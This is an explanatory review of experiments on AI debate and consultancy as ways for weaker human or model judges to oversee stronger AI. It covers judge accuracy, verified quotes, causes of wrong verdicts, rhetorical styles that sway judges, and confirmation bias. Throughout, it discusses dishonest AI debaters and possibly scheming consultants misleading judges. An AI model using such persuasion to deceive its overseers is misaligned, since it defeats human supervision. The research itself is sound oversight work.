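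However, if the expert is right more often, a judge can score well by trusting it. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who believed every answer would probably score higher than a weak judge who listened to a debate, even though nobody was supervising the AI.

They propose measuring how much better an expert does by telling the truth. If *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the expert's answer when the expert argues for the correct one, and *p*𝒻 is the same probability when the expert argues for the incorrect one, the agent score difference is

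log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*𝒻)

An expert who gets 0.8 for the truth and 0.6 for a lie has a difference of about 0.29 in natural logs. This measure does not depend on how often experts choose to lie, so it avoids the dispute over whether lying half the time is too often.

This does not overturn the earlier comparisons, though. If one counts wins instead of taking logarithms, the measure becomes *h* − *d*, which is twice the judge's accuracy minus one. In the New York experiment, this was about 0.48 for consultancy and 0.68 for debate. Requiring half of the consultants to lie is thus a reasonable way to find out how much more often honesty wins, even if it is a poor imitation of how AI systems normally behave.

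The new measure is more useful for comparing debate with other baselines. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version with a maximum score of 2 in a small test, with GPT-4o-mini judging 100 school mathematics problems. Debate scored about 1.4 and consultancy about 0.3, while the judge scored 1.24 working alone and 1.23 after reading a single argument with no chance to ask questions. Debate therefore looked far better than consultancy mainly because consultancy did so badly, and it improved only a little on the judge working alone. The judge in this test could see the whole problem, whereas a judge who cannot read a story has much more to gain from hearing about it.

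### An expert who chooses the answer

Another option is to let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that this can work even with an AI system that may be scheming, if its developers train it to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can. This depends on true answers being easier to defend convincingly than false ones.

The New York consultancies give some evidence that a consultant who wanted only to win would usually have done better by telling the truth, since judges believed honest human consultants more than twice as often as dishonest ones. But that is an average, and the false answer may be easier to defend on some questions. A consultant free to choose either answer could argue for the false one on just those questions.

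Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 debate study, disagreed with Roger, replying that judges are not experts and will find it very hard to tell truth from lies when they hear only one side. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge would see both and have to choose between them.

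Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared open consultancy with a matching form of debate, using only language models as judges. They reused existing sessions instead of running new ones in which the expert chose an answer. For open consultancy, they kept the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer was the one the same model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they treated the debater with that answer as the one who had chosen, while the opponent defended the other answer.

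On hidden-text tasks, the model's own answer was correct 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate, because they more often believed the consultant, who was usually right. But when the chosen answer was wrong, judges noticed the error far more often in debate. Kenton and colleagues care most about these cases, since training on a judge's verdicts would reinforce any mistake the judge accepted.

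Which procedure is more accurate therefore depends on how often the expert is wrong. Suppose that judges accept 95% of correct choices and reject 20% of wrong ones in consultancy, while in debate they accept 85% and reject 60%. If the expert is right 88% of the time, judges are accurate 86% of the time in consultancy and 82% in debate. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, they are accurate 65% of the time in consultancy and 75% in debate. With these invented figures, debate is more accurate when the expert is right less than 80% of the time, and consultancy is more accurate when the expert is right more often than that.

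In an online discussion of the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger pointed out that it does not answer the main question about open consultancy, which is whether an AI system trained to be as convincing as possible would choose to defend what it believes. Roger had also proposed trusting the consultant's answers after training, without a judge to question them.

### Both sides without rebuttal

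An opponent in a debate presents the judge with evidence for the other answer and replies to what the first debater has said. Arnesen and colleagues separated these two contributions by having consultants argue for both answers without seeing each other's speeches. Their debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, and each gave two speeches. The trained copy of GPT-4-Turbo judged 433 questions about stories it could not read.

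| Procedure | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, with replies | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and seven points more accurate with double consultancy than with single. Averaging two separate judgments accounts for four of those seven points, partly because it cancels out a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. The other three come from comparing the two cases directly. Everything else that distinguishes debate, including rebuttal, accounts for the remaining two points of its advantage. Judges were also about as accurate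 when each debater gave only one speech, so that nobody could reply, as when each gave two.

Human debaters may get more out of rebuttal than GPT-4 debaters do. The New York judges rated how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, giving human debaters an average of 2.5 and GPT-4 debaters 1.6. Michael and colleagues did not test double consultancy, so their results cannot show how much of the ten-point advantage came from debaters replying to each other.

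The debate about "The Cool War" suggests that an honest debater helps the judge both by presenting evidence and by replying to the opponent's. The honest debater quoted the Cubans' complaint in the opening speech, so a second consultant could have supplied it. But in the final verdict, the judge cited a later point about the order of events, which the honest debater made in reply to the opponent's evidence.

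An opponent may also affect what a model learns in training. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve it. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before this training. The trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that change varied widely and was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The consultants' success with the judge they had trained against also poorly predicted their success with a different model, GPT-4o, whereas the debaters' success with the first judge predicted their success with GPT-4o almost perfectly.

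## How the result depends on what the judge can check

In 2022, researchers at New York University ran two experiments on the same kind of story and found that arguments for opposing answers did not help human judges. Samuel Bowman worked on both, and on the 2023 experiment that found a benefit. One large difference is that only the 2022 judges could look at the story.

### One argument for each answer

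For the first experiment, published in April 2022 as *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read stories from a draft of QuALITY and argue for one of two answers to each question. An argument could have up to 500 characters, and the writer supported it with one to three snippets copied from the story. Writers earned 10 cents for every judge who picked their answer if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, because a false answer is harder to defend. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, and half the arguments are for correct answers.

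The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. While the timer ran, they could see the whole story. In some sessions they also saw the snippets, and in others both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took them to that part of the story. The judges earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer.

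Judges did best with the snippets and no arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges answered these correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets added, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

The snippets came from two writers on opposite sides, so even the judges who saw no arguments had evidence picked by each side. Judges benefited from this evidence but not from the arguments the writers added to it.

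Many judges may hardly have read the arguments. Their median time was 54 seconds with snippets and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments, although two full-length arguments total about 170 words. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading, and 19 gave unclear answers. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

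Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick an answer for every ten extra words of argument in its favor, even though arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for incorrect ones.

Parrish and colleagues doubted that the short time limit explained the result, because limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds had made almost no difference in a pilot. They thought it might matter more that the two writers had worked independently, so neither had pointed out what was wrong with the other's argument.

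### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this idea in the second experiment, published in October 2022 as *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired writers to read the existing arguments and write a counter-argument to one of each pair.

One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The correct answer is that it must deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect answer is that it must deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both original writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer with the wrong answer called this typical of bounty hunters, and the other pointed out that the story never mentions any. A judge with the story open can check this by searching for the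 word "bounty", but a judge who sees only quotes cannot, and has to notice that the writer with the wrong answer never quoted a mention of bounty hunters.

The researchers tried out 32 freelance judges in a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story throughout. They answered once after reading the original arguments and snippets, and again after reading the counter-arguments and any new snippets. For comparison, they answered other questions with the snippets alone.

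Judges answered on a seven-point slider and could abstain by leaving it in the middle. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining paid best for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%, after finding that judges were too confident. The table shows the second judgments.

| Payment scheme and material | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when the judge gave an answer |
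|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, story and snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% threshold, arguments and counter-arguments added | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% threshold, story and snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% threshold, arguments and counter-arguments added | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy under either scheme. The counter-arguments also made no significant difference. Under the 60% threshold, judges who read arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after them.

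Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read four of the stories and rated all the arguments about them, and both sides averaged above 7 out of 10. They also found that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for incorrect answers, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

The questions may have been part of the problem. Some had one plainly true answer and one plainly false one, which put the dishonest writer at a strong disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were somewhat defensible. The 2023 experiment used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the official answer, which should have removed some of the questions with two defensible answers.

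### What changed in 2023

The later experiment differed from the earlier two in almost every respect.

| | April 2022 | October 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it for 90 seconds | All of it for five minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quoted or described |
| Replies | None | One counter-argument to each argument | As many rounds as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average |
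| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes, in every round |
| Time to decide | 90 seconds, plus 30 to submit | Five minutes per judgment | No limit, but a small penalty for each extra round |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers chosen for accuracy | Participants who also debated |
| Judge's incentive | Bonus for each correct answer | Bonus or deduction that depended on confidence | Hourly pay and a place on a leaderboard |
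| Comparison | Same story, with or without snippets | Same story and snippets | A single expert who might be dishonest |

The comparisons in the last row measure different things. The baseline for debate in 2022 was a judge who had the story and the best quotes from both sides, while in 2023 it was consultancy, in which a dishonest expert could keep the best evidence from the judge. An opponent may therefore help by bringing out evidence, as the 2023 result suggests, and still add nothing for a judge who already has that evidence. The 2023 experiment had no sessions with quotes alone, so it cannot show how much the debaters' arguments added to their quotes.

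Michael and colleagues suspect three other reasons for the different results. Their debaters always knew there could be another round, so they had more reason to avoid claims that an opponent could refute. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not see the story and had to rely on the debate, whereas the judges in 2022 may have learned more from skimming the story than from reading the arguments. Michael and colleagues did not vary any of these features separately.

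In a later study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they asked questions. This suggests that judges' questions are unimportant, at least when the debaters are AI systems.

The evidence on replies supports the same conclusion. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds before language-model judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. With more rounds, weaker judges became less accurate, apparently because they could not keep track of longer exchanges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic problems and found no measurable change in the judges' performance. However, the debaters in these experiments were models that had not been trained to debate, and the number of rounds was fixed in advance. The idea that people argue more honestly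 when another round is always possible remains a conjecture.

Hiding the story from the judge is the best-supported explanation for the result. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, language-model judges did better with debate than when answering alone if a text was hidden from them, but results were mixed when they had the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself with no hidden text, and on nine of ten standard question sets it did worse as a judge than when it simply answered the questions. But none of these experiments tested the explanation directly by showing the same debates to people with and without the story.

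Human judges, too, can benefit from debate without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues found that debates about little-known scientific topics made people more accurate, although the debaters had no private document. Consultancy on the same topics did not help, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But these judges could still learn things they did not know from the debates, which makes them more like judges who cannot see a story than like the judges of 2022.

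Judges also have to use the access they have. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the judge saw each problem and a proposed answer, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and made no difference in the other two. The critics in those two pairings were hardly better than the judges at recognising a wrong answer. Once a critic had spoken, the judges also checked much less of the work themselves, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony rather than as a claim they could test.

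### Removing the quotes or the arguments

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in which the experts could use only verified quotes, only unverified arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played the experts and the judge.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotes alone. An expert arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotes. Quotes alone gave an expert arguing for the right answer a strong advantage, and allowing prose as well reduced it.

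The result agrees with the first experiment of 2022, in which people did slightly better with snippets alone than with snippets and arguments. It does not show that human judges who cannot see the text would also do best with quotes alone, because a person who has never read the story may need a debater to explain who the characters are and how two distant passages fit together. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments partly because people find them more natural to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

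Debaters put each quote between markers, and a quote checker searched the story for the exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled each quote as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones. Language-model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotes anyway, so the labels are useful only if the judge pays attention to them.

### When a few checks are worse than none

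A small experiment in 2026 let the judge choose what to check. The experimenter used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model with about 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated each question for three rounds. The judge was either a third copy or a model with about 8 billion parameters.

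The judge could not see the description. After reading the debate, it could ask a separate fact-checking model a limited number of questions about whether the description supported a particular statement. The fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checking questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
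| Smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each judge's error rate was 7.5 percentage points higher with two questions than with none. The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these errors.

In about 60% of these cases for the larger judge, the fact-checker rejected a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the Directorate had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The fact-checker should have replied "not addressed" but replied "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar.

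The smaller judge had a different problem in about 80% of its cases. It checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better argument.

Each figure for zero to five questions comes from 318 debates, three on each of the 106 questions. The larger judge's increase from 1.9% to 9.4% is a rise from 6 wrong verdicts to about 30, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller judge's wrong verdicts rose from about 59 to 83, which is less certain to be a real difference, and its increase with a single question could easily be noise. The 106 questions concern only three worlds, so the debates are less independent than their number suggests. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from 39 debates, and would not be surprising even if the true error rate were 5%.

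The larger judge's 98% accuracy without any checks is also suspicious, since it had no prior information about the worlds. The dishonest debaters may have been weak, or the wording may have given the answers away. In the one question published in full, only the correct answer cites specific figures. The experiment did not test judges without a debate, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. The results do show that a judge with little information may check the wrong thing or misread the result. They don't show that a few checks would reduce accuracy in a harder debate, because a judge that starts near 100% has little room to improve by checking.

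### What verified quotes do for the honest debater

Verified quotes avoid some of these problems. The judge reads the text's own words instead of a one-word ruling on a paraphrase. The debaters, who know the text, also choose which parts the judge sees, and the honest debater has a strong incentive to choose the passage that settles the question.

A simple model shows why verification favours the honest side. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the honest debater has a convincing quote, and *w* the share on which the dishonest debater has one. Suppose that the two are independent, and that the judge sides with whichever debater has the only convincing quote and guesses if both or neither have one. Then

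accuracy = ½ + ½(*r* − *w*)

In an invented example where quotes are verified, the honest debater finds a convincing quote on 80% of questions and the dishonest debater on 30%, and the judge is right 75% of the time. Without verification, the dishonest debater can invent a quote for every question. If the honest debater still uses only real quotes, a judge who trusts both sides is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A more careful judge would ignore the quotes and be right half the time. Khan and colleagues expect the same problem in practice, because without verified evidence a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

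Verification limits *w* to what the text allows, which can still be a lot. A real quote can mislead out of context, as Pashkov's remark about disturbances did, so the judge still needs to hear from an opposing debater.

Verification doesn't raise *r* either. The honest debater has to find the right passage, and the text has to contain one short enough to quote. An answer that depends on the tone of a whole story may have no such passage. Outside reading comprehension, debaters would need other forms of evidence. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They also point out that a model may know things from its training that it cannot trace to any source. A debater relying on such knowledge can give the judge only unverified prose, which a dishonest debater can write just as freely.

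## How human judges go wrong

A judge who can trust every quote may still pick the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues reread the 24 human debates in which this happened and labelled each one with its causes. Khan and colleagues did the same for about 57 debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. (Consultancies mostly failed for another reason, because the judge never saw the key evidence.)

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
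|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| False intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | No such category |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | No such category |
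| Question or official answer was faulty | 13% | No such category |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% | Not possible |
| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 8% | No such category |
| Honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% | No such category |
| Correct answer was hard to prove with quotes | No such category | 26% |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

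The coders could assign several causes to one debate, so the percentages add up to more than 100. They found an average of 2.4 causes per debate between people and 1.8 per debate between models.

### Weak evidence, missed arguments and early stopping

In both experiments, the most common problem was the honest debater's use of evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater often failed to use a quote from the story that clearly supported the correct answer or disproved a claim by the dishonest debater. The models also repeated quotes from earlier rounds when they could have added new ones. With so few debates, the difference between 46% and 67% could be due to chance.

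Michael and colleagues find this hopeful, because a more skilled honest debater would have found the missing evidence. But they also expect dishonest debaters to improve, and the error table cannot show which improvement would matter more.

Judges also overlooked arguments that the honest debater had made clearly. The judge in the debate about "The Cool War" recovered from such a mistake only because the debate continued.

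In six of the 24 debates, the judge stopped after the opening speeches, before either debater had replied to the other, and so was effectively deciding a double consultancy. In two more debates, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so neither debater could answer the judge's new reasoning. The penalty for continuing was small, but Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round also deterred judges. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three partly to prevent early stopping.

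The two tables differ most on intuition. Dishonest debaters in New York played on a judge's false assumption in about seven of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, while the other team blamed intuition in about three of 57. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the teams may have used the label differently. Human debaters may also be better than GPT-4-Turbo at guessing what another person will naturally believe.

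Distrusting a debater caught in a lie usually serves judges well, but it can also mislead them. The New York debates had no rule against lying, yet judges usually turned sharply against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This hurts an honest debater whose opponent persuades the judge that one of the honest debater's true statements is a lie. In at least one debate, the honest debater did lie, thinking it would help.

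### What the coders could not see

According to the New York table, rhetoric played a part in only two wrong verdicts. Including the three in which the judge relied on superficial behaviour brings the total to at most five, or about a fifth of all wrong verdicts. There are several reasons to think that both tables understate the effect of persuasion.

The coders knew the correct answer and could read the story, which made the missing quote easy to spot and the dishonest debater's case look weak. The judge had neither advantage, and may have found the same case convincing because of how the debater presented it. All four people who coded the New York errors had also debated and judged in the experiment, so some may have coded their own debates.

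Khan and colleagues also used the judges' written explanations, which record only the reasons a judge is aware of and willing to give. A judge impressed by a confident tone will probably mention the argument made in that tone, and a coder may then blame the honest debater for not rebutting it. The team had no category for rhetoric, so it could not have counted such a case as persuasion anyway.

Both teams coded only wrong verdicts, which makes it hard to tell what caused the errors from what is common in debates generally. If honest debaters also overlook good evidence in 46% of the debates they win, the oversight does not explain why they lose the others. The same is true of stopping after one round. The coders would have had to label a sample of correct verdicts too, preferably without knowing which verdicts were correct.

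The tables also can't show how many correct verdicts depended on the dishonest debater lying poorly. Michael and colleagues point out that identifying a dishonest debater's missed opportunity requires inventing a better lie, then guessing whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have refuted it. An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing how one side argues and comparing the verdicts.

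### Four rhetorical styles

Liu and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in October 2026, using four short detective stories with known culprits. In each story, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. Each debater described the case, accused a suspect and replied to the other side, making six speeches in all. The judges read only the speeches and could not ask questions. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts, but the judges had no way to check.

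The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one side's accusation and reply in one of four styles. For each story, they made two versions of each style for each side. With the four original debates, this gave

4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates

The study recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit. The table shows how much each style moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

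| Style | Intended effect on the judge | Shift, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Facts from the opening speech keep shaping how the judge sees the case | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | The judge accepts flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Professional-sounding terms make the debater seem more expert | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
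| Verbosity | Extra words and detail make the case seem more complete | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect of the styles is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but no single style's effect is. Only about 75 people judged each style, and the differences between styles could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that this mixture of styles sways judges, but it can't show that jargon or any other single style does.

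The 8.6 points are the average shift towards the side using one of the styles. When the first speaker used one, 66.9% of judges chose that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift is half of this difference of about 17 points.

In the original debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used one of the styles. Compared with the originals, the styles helped the second speaker by about 21 points and did not help the first speaker. The 8.6-point figure is therefore an average of two very different estimates, although the imbalance may be noise because only 72 people judged the original debates.

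### How much the experiment shows about debate

Before using a rewritten debate, Liu and colleagues showed it to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the style and none switched away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. Jargon or padding that hasn't been screened this way could therefore have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever persuades the judge, so the screened debates may be a better guide to what a trained debater would do. Liu and colleagues did not test whether models learn these styles on their own.

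A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same. If the first speaker's accusation now contained a fallacy, the second speaker still replied to the original accusation and so could not point out the flaw. The result shows that judges do not reliably see through these styles on their own. A debater who could reply to the new speech might or might not have reduced the effect.

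Besides making the verbose speeches longer, the researchers gave the debater an additional reason to support the accusation, so some of the 11.1-point shift may be a sensible response to that reason.

The debates were also very hard to judge. Judges named the culprit about 52% of the time across all 68, and they did no better with the four originals. People who learn almost nothing from the content of a debate may depend more on its style. The same styles might have mattered less in the hidden-text experiments with verified quotes, where judges were right in 84% and 88% of debates.

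Honest and dishonest debaters used these styles equally often, so the styles swayed judges towards the honest side about as often as towards the dishonest side. The styles therefore did not cause the low accuracy, though they would lower it if only dishonest debaters used them.

### Speaking order or different stories?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial effect of speaking order. They say they can estimate it without confounding because the honest debater spoke first in two stories and second in the other two.

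But the honest debater always went first in the debates about a missing quarterback or a diamond necklace, and always went second in those about a missing briefcase or a stolen trophy. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories.

Accuracy clearly depended on the story. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, it was 72% for the quarterback story and 66% for the necklace, compared with 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The honest debater spoke second in both the trophy and briefcase stories, yet their accuracy rates differed by 22 points, as much as the supposed effect of speaking order.

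The screening models' results give a small reason to doubt that the second pair was simply harder. On the four original debates, the models were right in 5 of 12 judgments when the honest debater spoke first and 8 of 12 when the honest debater spoke second. But there were only 24 judgments, and models and people may find different stories hard.

The experimenters would have to run each story in both orders to separate the two explanations. Khan and colleagues did randomise which answer came first and found that position made little difference to people who read a debate. The 8.6-point shift does not have the same problem, because rewritten speeches appeared equally often on each side of every story.

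### Noticing the style

After giving a verdict, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate, meaning features of style or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of the 297 who had read a rewritten debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an original. Only 30% could name the side that had used one of the styles, and 11% could name the style.

Judges who named the right side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the style may lead people to discount the argument. The verdict may also have influenced the answer, since the question came afterwards and someone who has just rejected a speaker may be more willing to call that speaker biased.

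Noticing the style did not make people more accurate, either. Those who identified which debater was using it judged the debate correctly 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The debater using the style was honest half the time, so a judge who distrusted every padded speech would reject some true ones.

Experience did not clearly help judges. People who said they knew the particular style a debater used were just as likely as others to side with that debater. Judges very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity, but that difference is barely significant and could be due to chance, since the researchers tested several kinds of experience.

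The judges' written explanations show why a coder might miss the influence of style. In the story about the necklace, the honest debater accuses a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet, and the dishonest debater accuses a colonel with a baggy suit. One judge chose the colonel because the suit's large pockets gave him "a better opportunity" to take the necklace. The judge called the dishonest debater, whose speeches were more verbose, more persuasive but explained the choice by the pockets, which a coder would probably record as a mistake about the evidence. It is impossible to know whether the extra words affected this judge, because the effect is visible only in a comparison across many judges.

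### Confidence

In the detective study, a supervisor could not have used the judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to set aside. Judges rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the 107 who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to have chosen the side using one of the styles.

Confidence was more informative in the hidden-text experiments, but the two main ones showed opposite errors. Michael and colleagues found that judges of human debates were too cautious below 90% confidence and too sure above it. Judges who ended a debate at 95% confidence or higher were right only 88% of the time. Using only those verdicts would have raised accuracy by four percentage points, from 84% for all debates.

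Khan and colleagues found that their judges were underconfident in debates. Discarding the less confident verdicts worked better there, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct. Underconfidence is also less dangerous for a supervisor than overconfidence, because it means rejecting some good verdicts rather than accepting bad ones.

The difference may be partly due to how the experimenters collected the ratings. In the later study, judges could not report more than 95% confidence, even when they were certain. If judges who were certain were right 98% of the time, the limit would make them look underconfident. The limit also prevented mistakes made at 99% confidence, which the New York scoring rule penalized heavily.

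The judges in the later study had also practised. At first, the researchers showed them a score that should have rewarded accurate confidence, but many judges thought they would score best by always reporting the highest confidence. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for good calibration, and had them play a calibration game for one or two hours. Nobody compared trained judges with untrained ones, so it's unclear whether the game explains the result. The New York judges had a mathematically sound scoring rule, saw the score each answer would give them, and got feedback after every debate, but they were still overconfident at the top of the scale.

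### Searching for evidence after hearing the AI's answer

In most debate experiments, the judge starts with no strong opinion and does not know which answer an AI system would give. A real supervisor may know or guess that answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who tried to check a single AI system's answer after hearing it. This was not a debate, but it shows what can happen when a judge begins with a reason to believe one side.

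In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised the probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

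People were more confident in the AI's answer after researching the question than before, even when the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern among 39 participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. People's confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

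Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may then trust the conclusion too.

The experiment does not rule out another explanation, which is that the AI may have been wrong on questions where online sources are misleading too. Even an unbiased person could then have become more confident in the wrong answer. A comparison with people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer would help, but only ten people did this, too few to settle the matter. They were right 73% of the time overall.

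Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference to accuracy. Specialists judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have improved accuracy.

A smaller task offers some support for hearing both sides. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four questions each after talking to an AI model, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. When the AI's own answer was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were more accurate, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Across all questions, the people who had read both arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, and their accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' from talking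 to the AI.

They also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works while people know things the model does not, but it gives no protection on questions where only the model could know the answer, which are the ones debate is meant for.

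### Extra rounds, checklists and several judges

Michael and colleagues propose making judges continue for at least one more round after the opening speeches, and again after changing sides. In their experiment, eight of the 24 wrong verdicts came from stopping at one of these points. If an extra round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. Another option is to reward correct verdicts more.

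An extra round can help a judge, but it also gives a dishonest debater another chance to talk the judge out of a correct verdict. Language-model judges did best after one or two rounds. Human judges may be different. Of the 16 who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. But nobody has yet compared requiring extra rounds with letting judges stop when they choose in the same experiment.

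Liu and colleagues suggest checklists, which legal scholars have recommended for judges in court. Before choosing an answer, a judge would rate each side's evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. This could help judges notice arguments like those overlooked by the judges in New York. It is less clear whether a checklist would reduce the influence of style, because a judge impressed by a verbose speech might also give it high marks for evidence.

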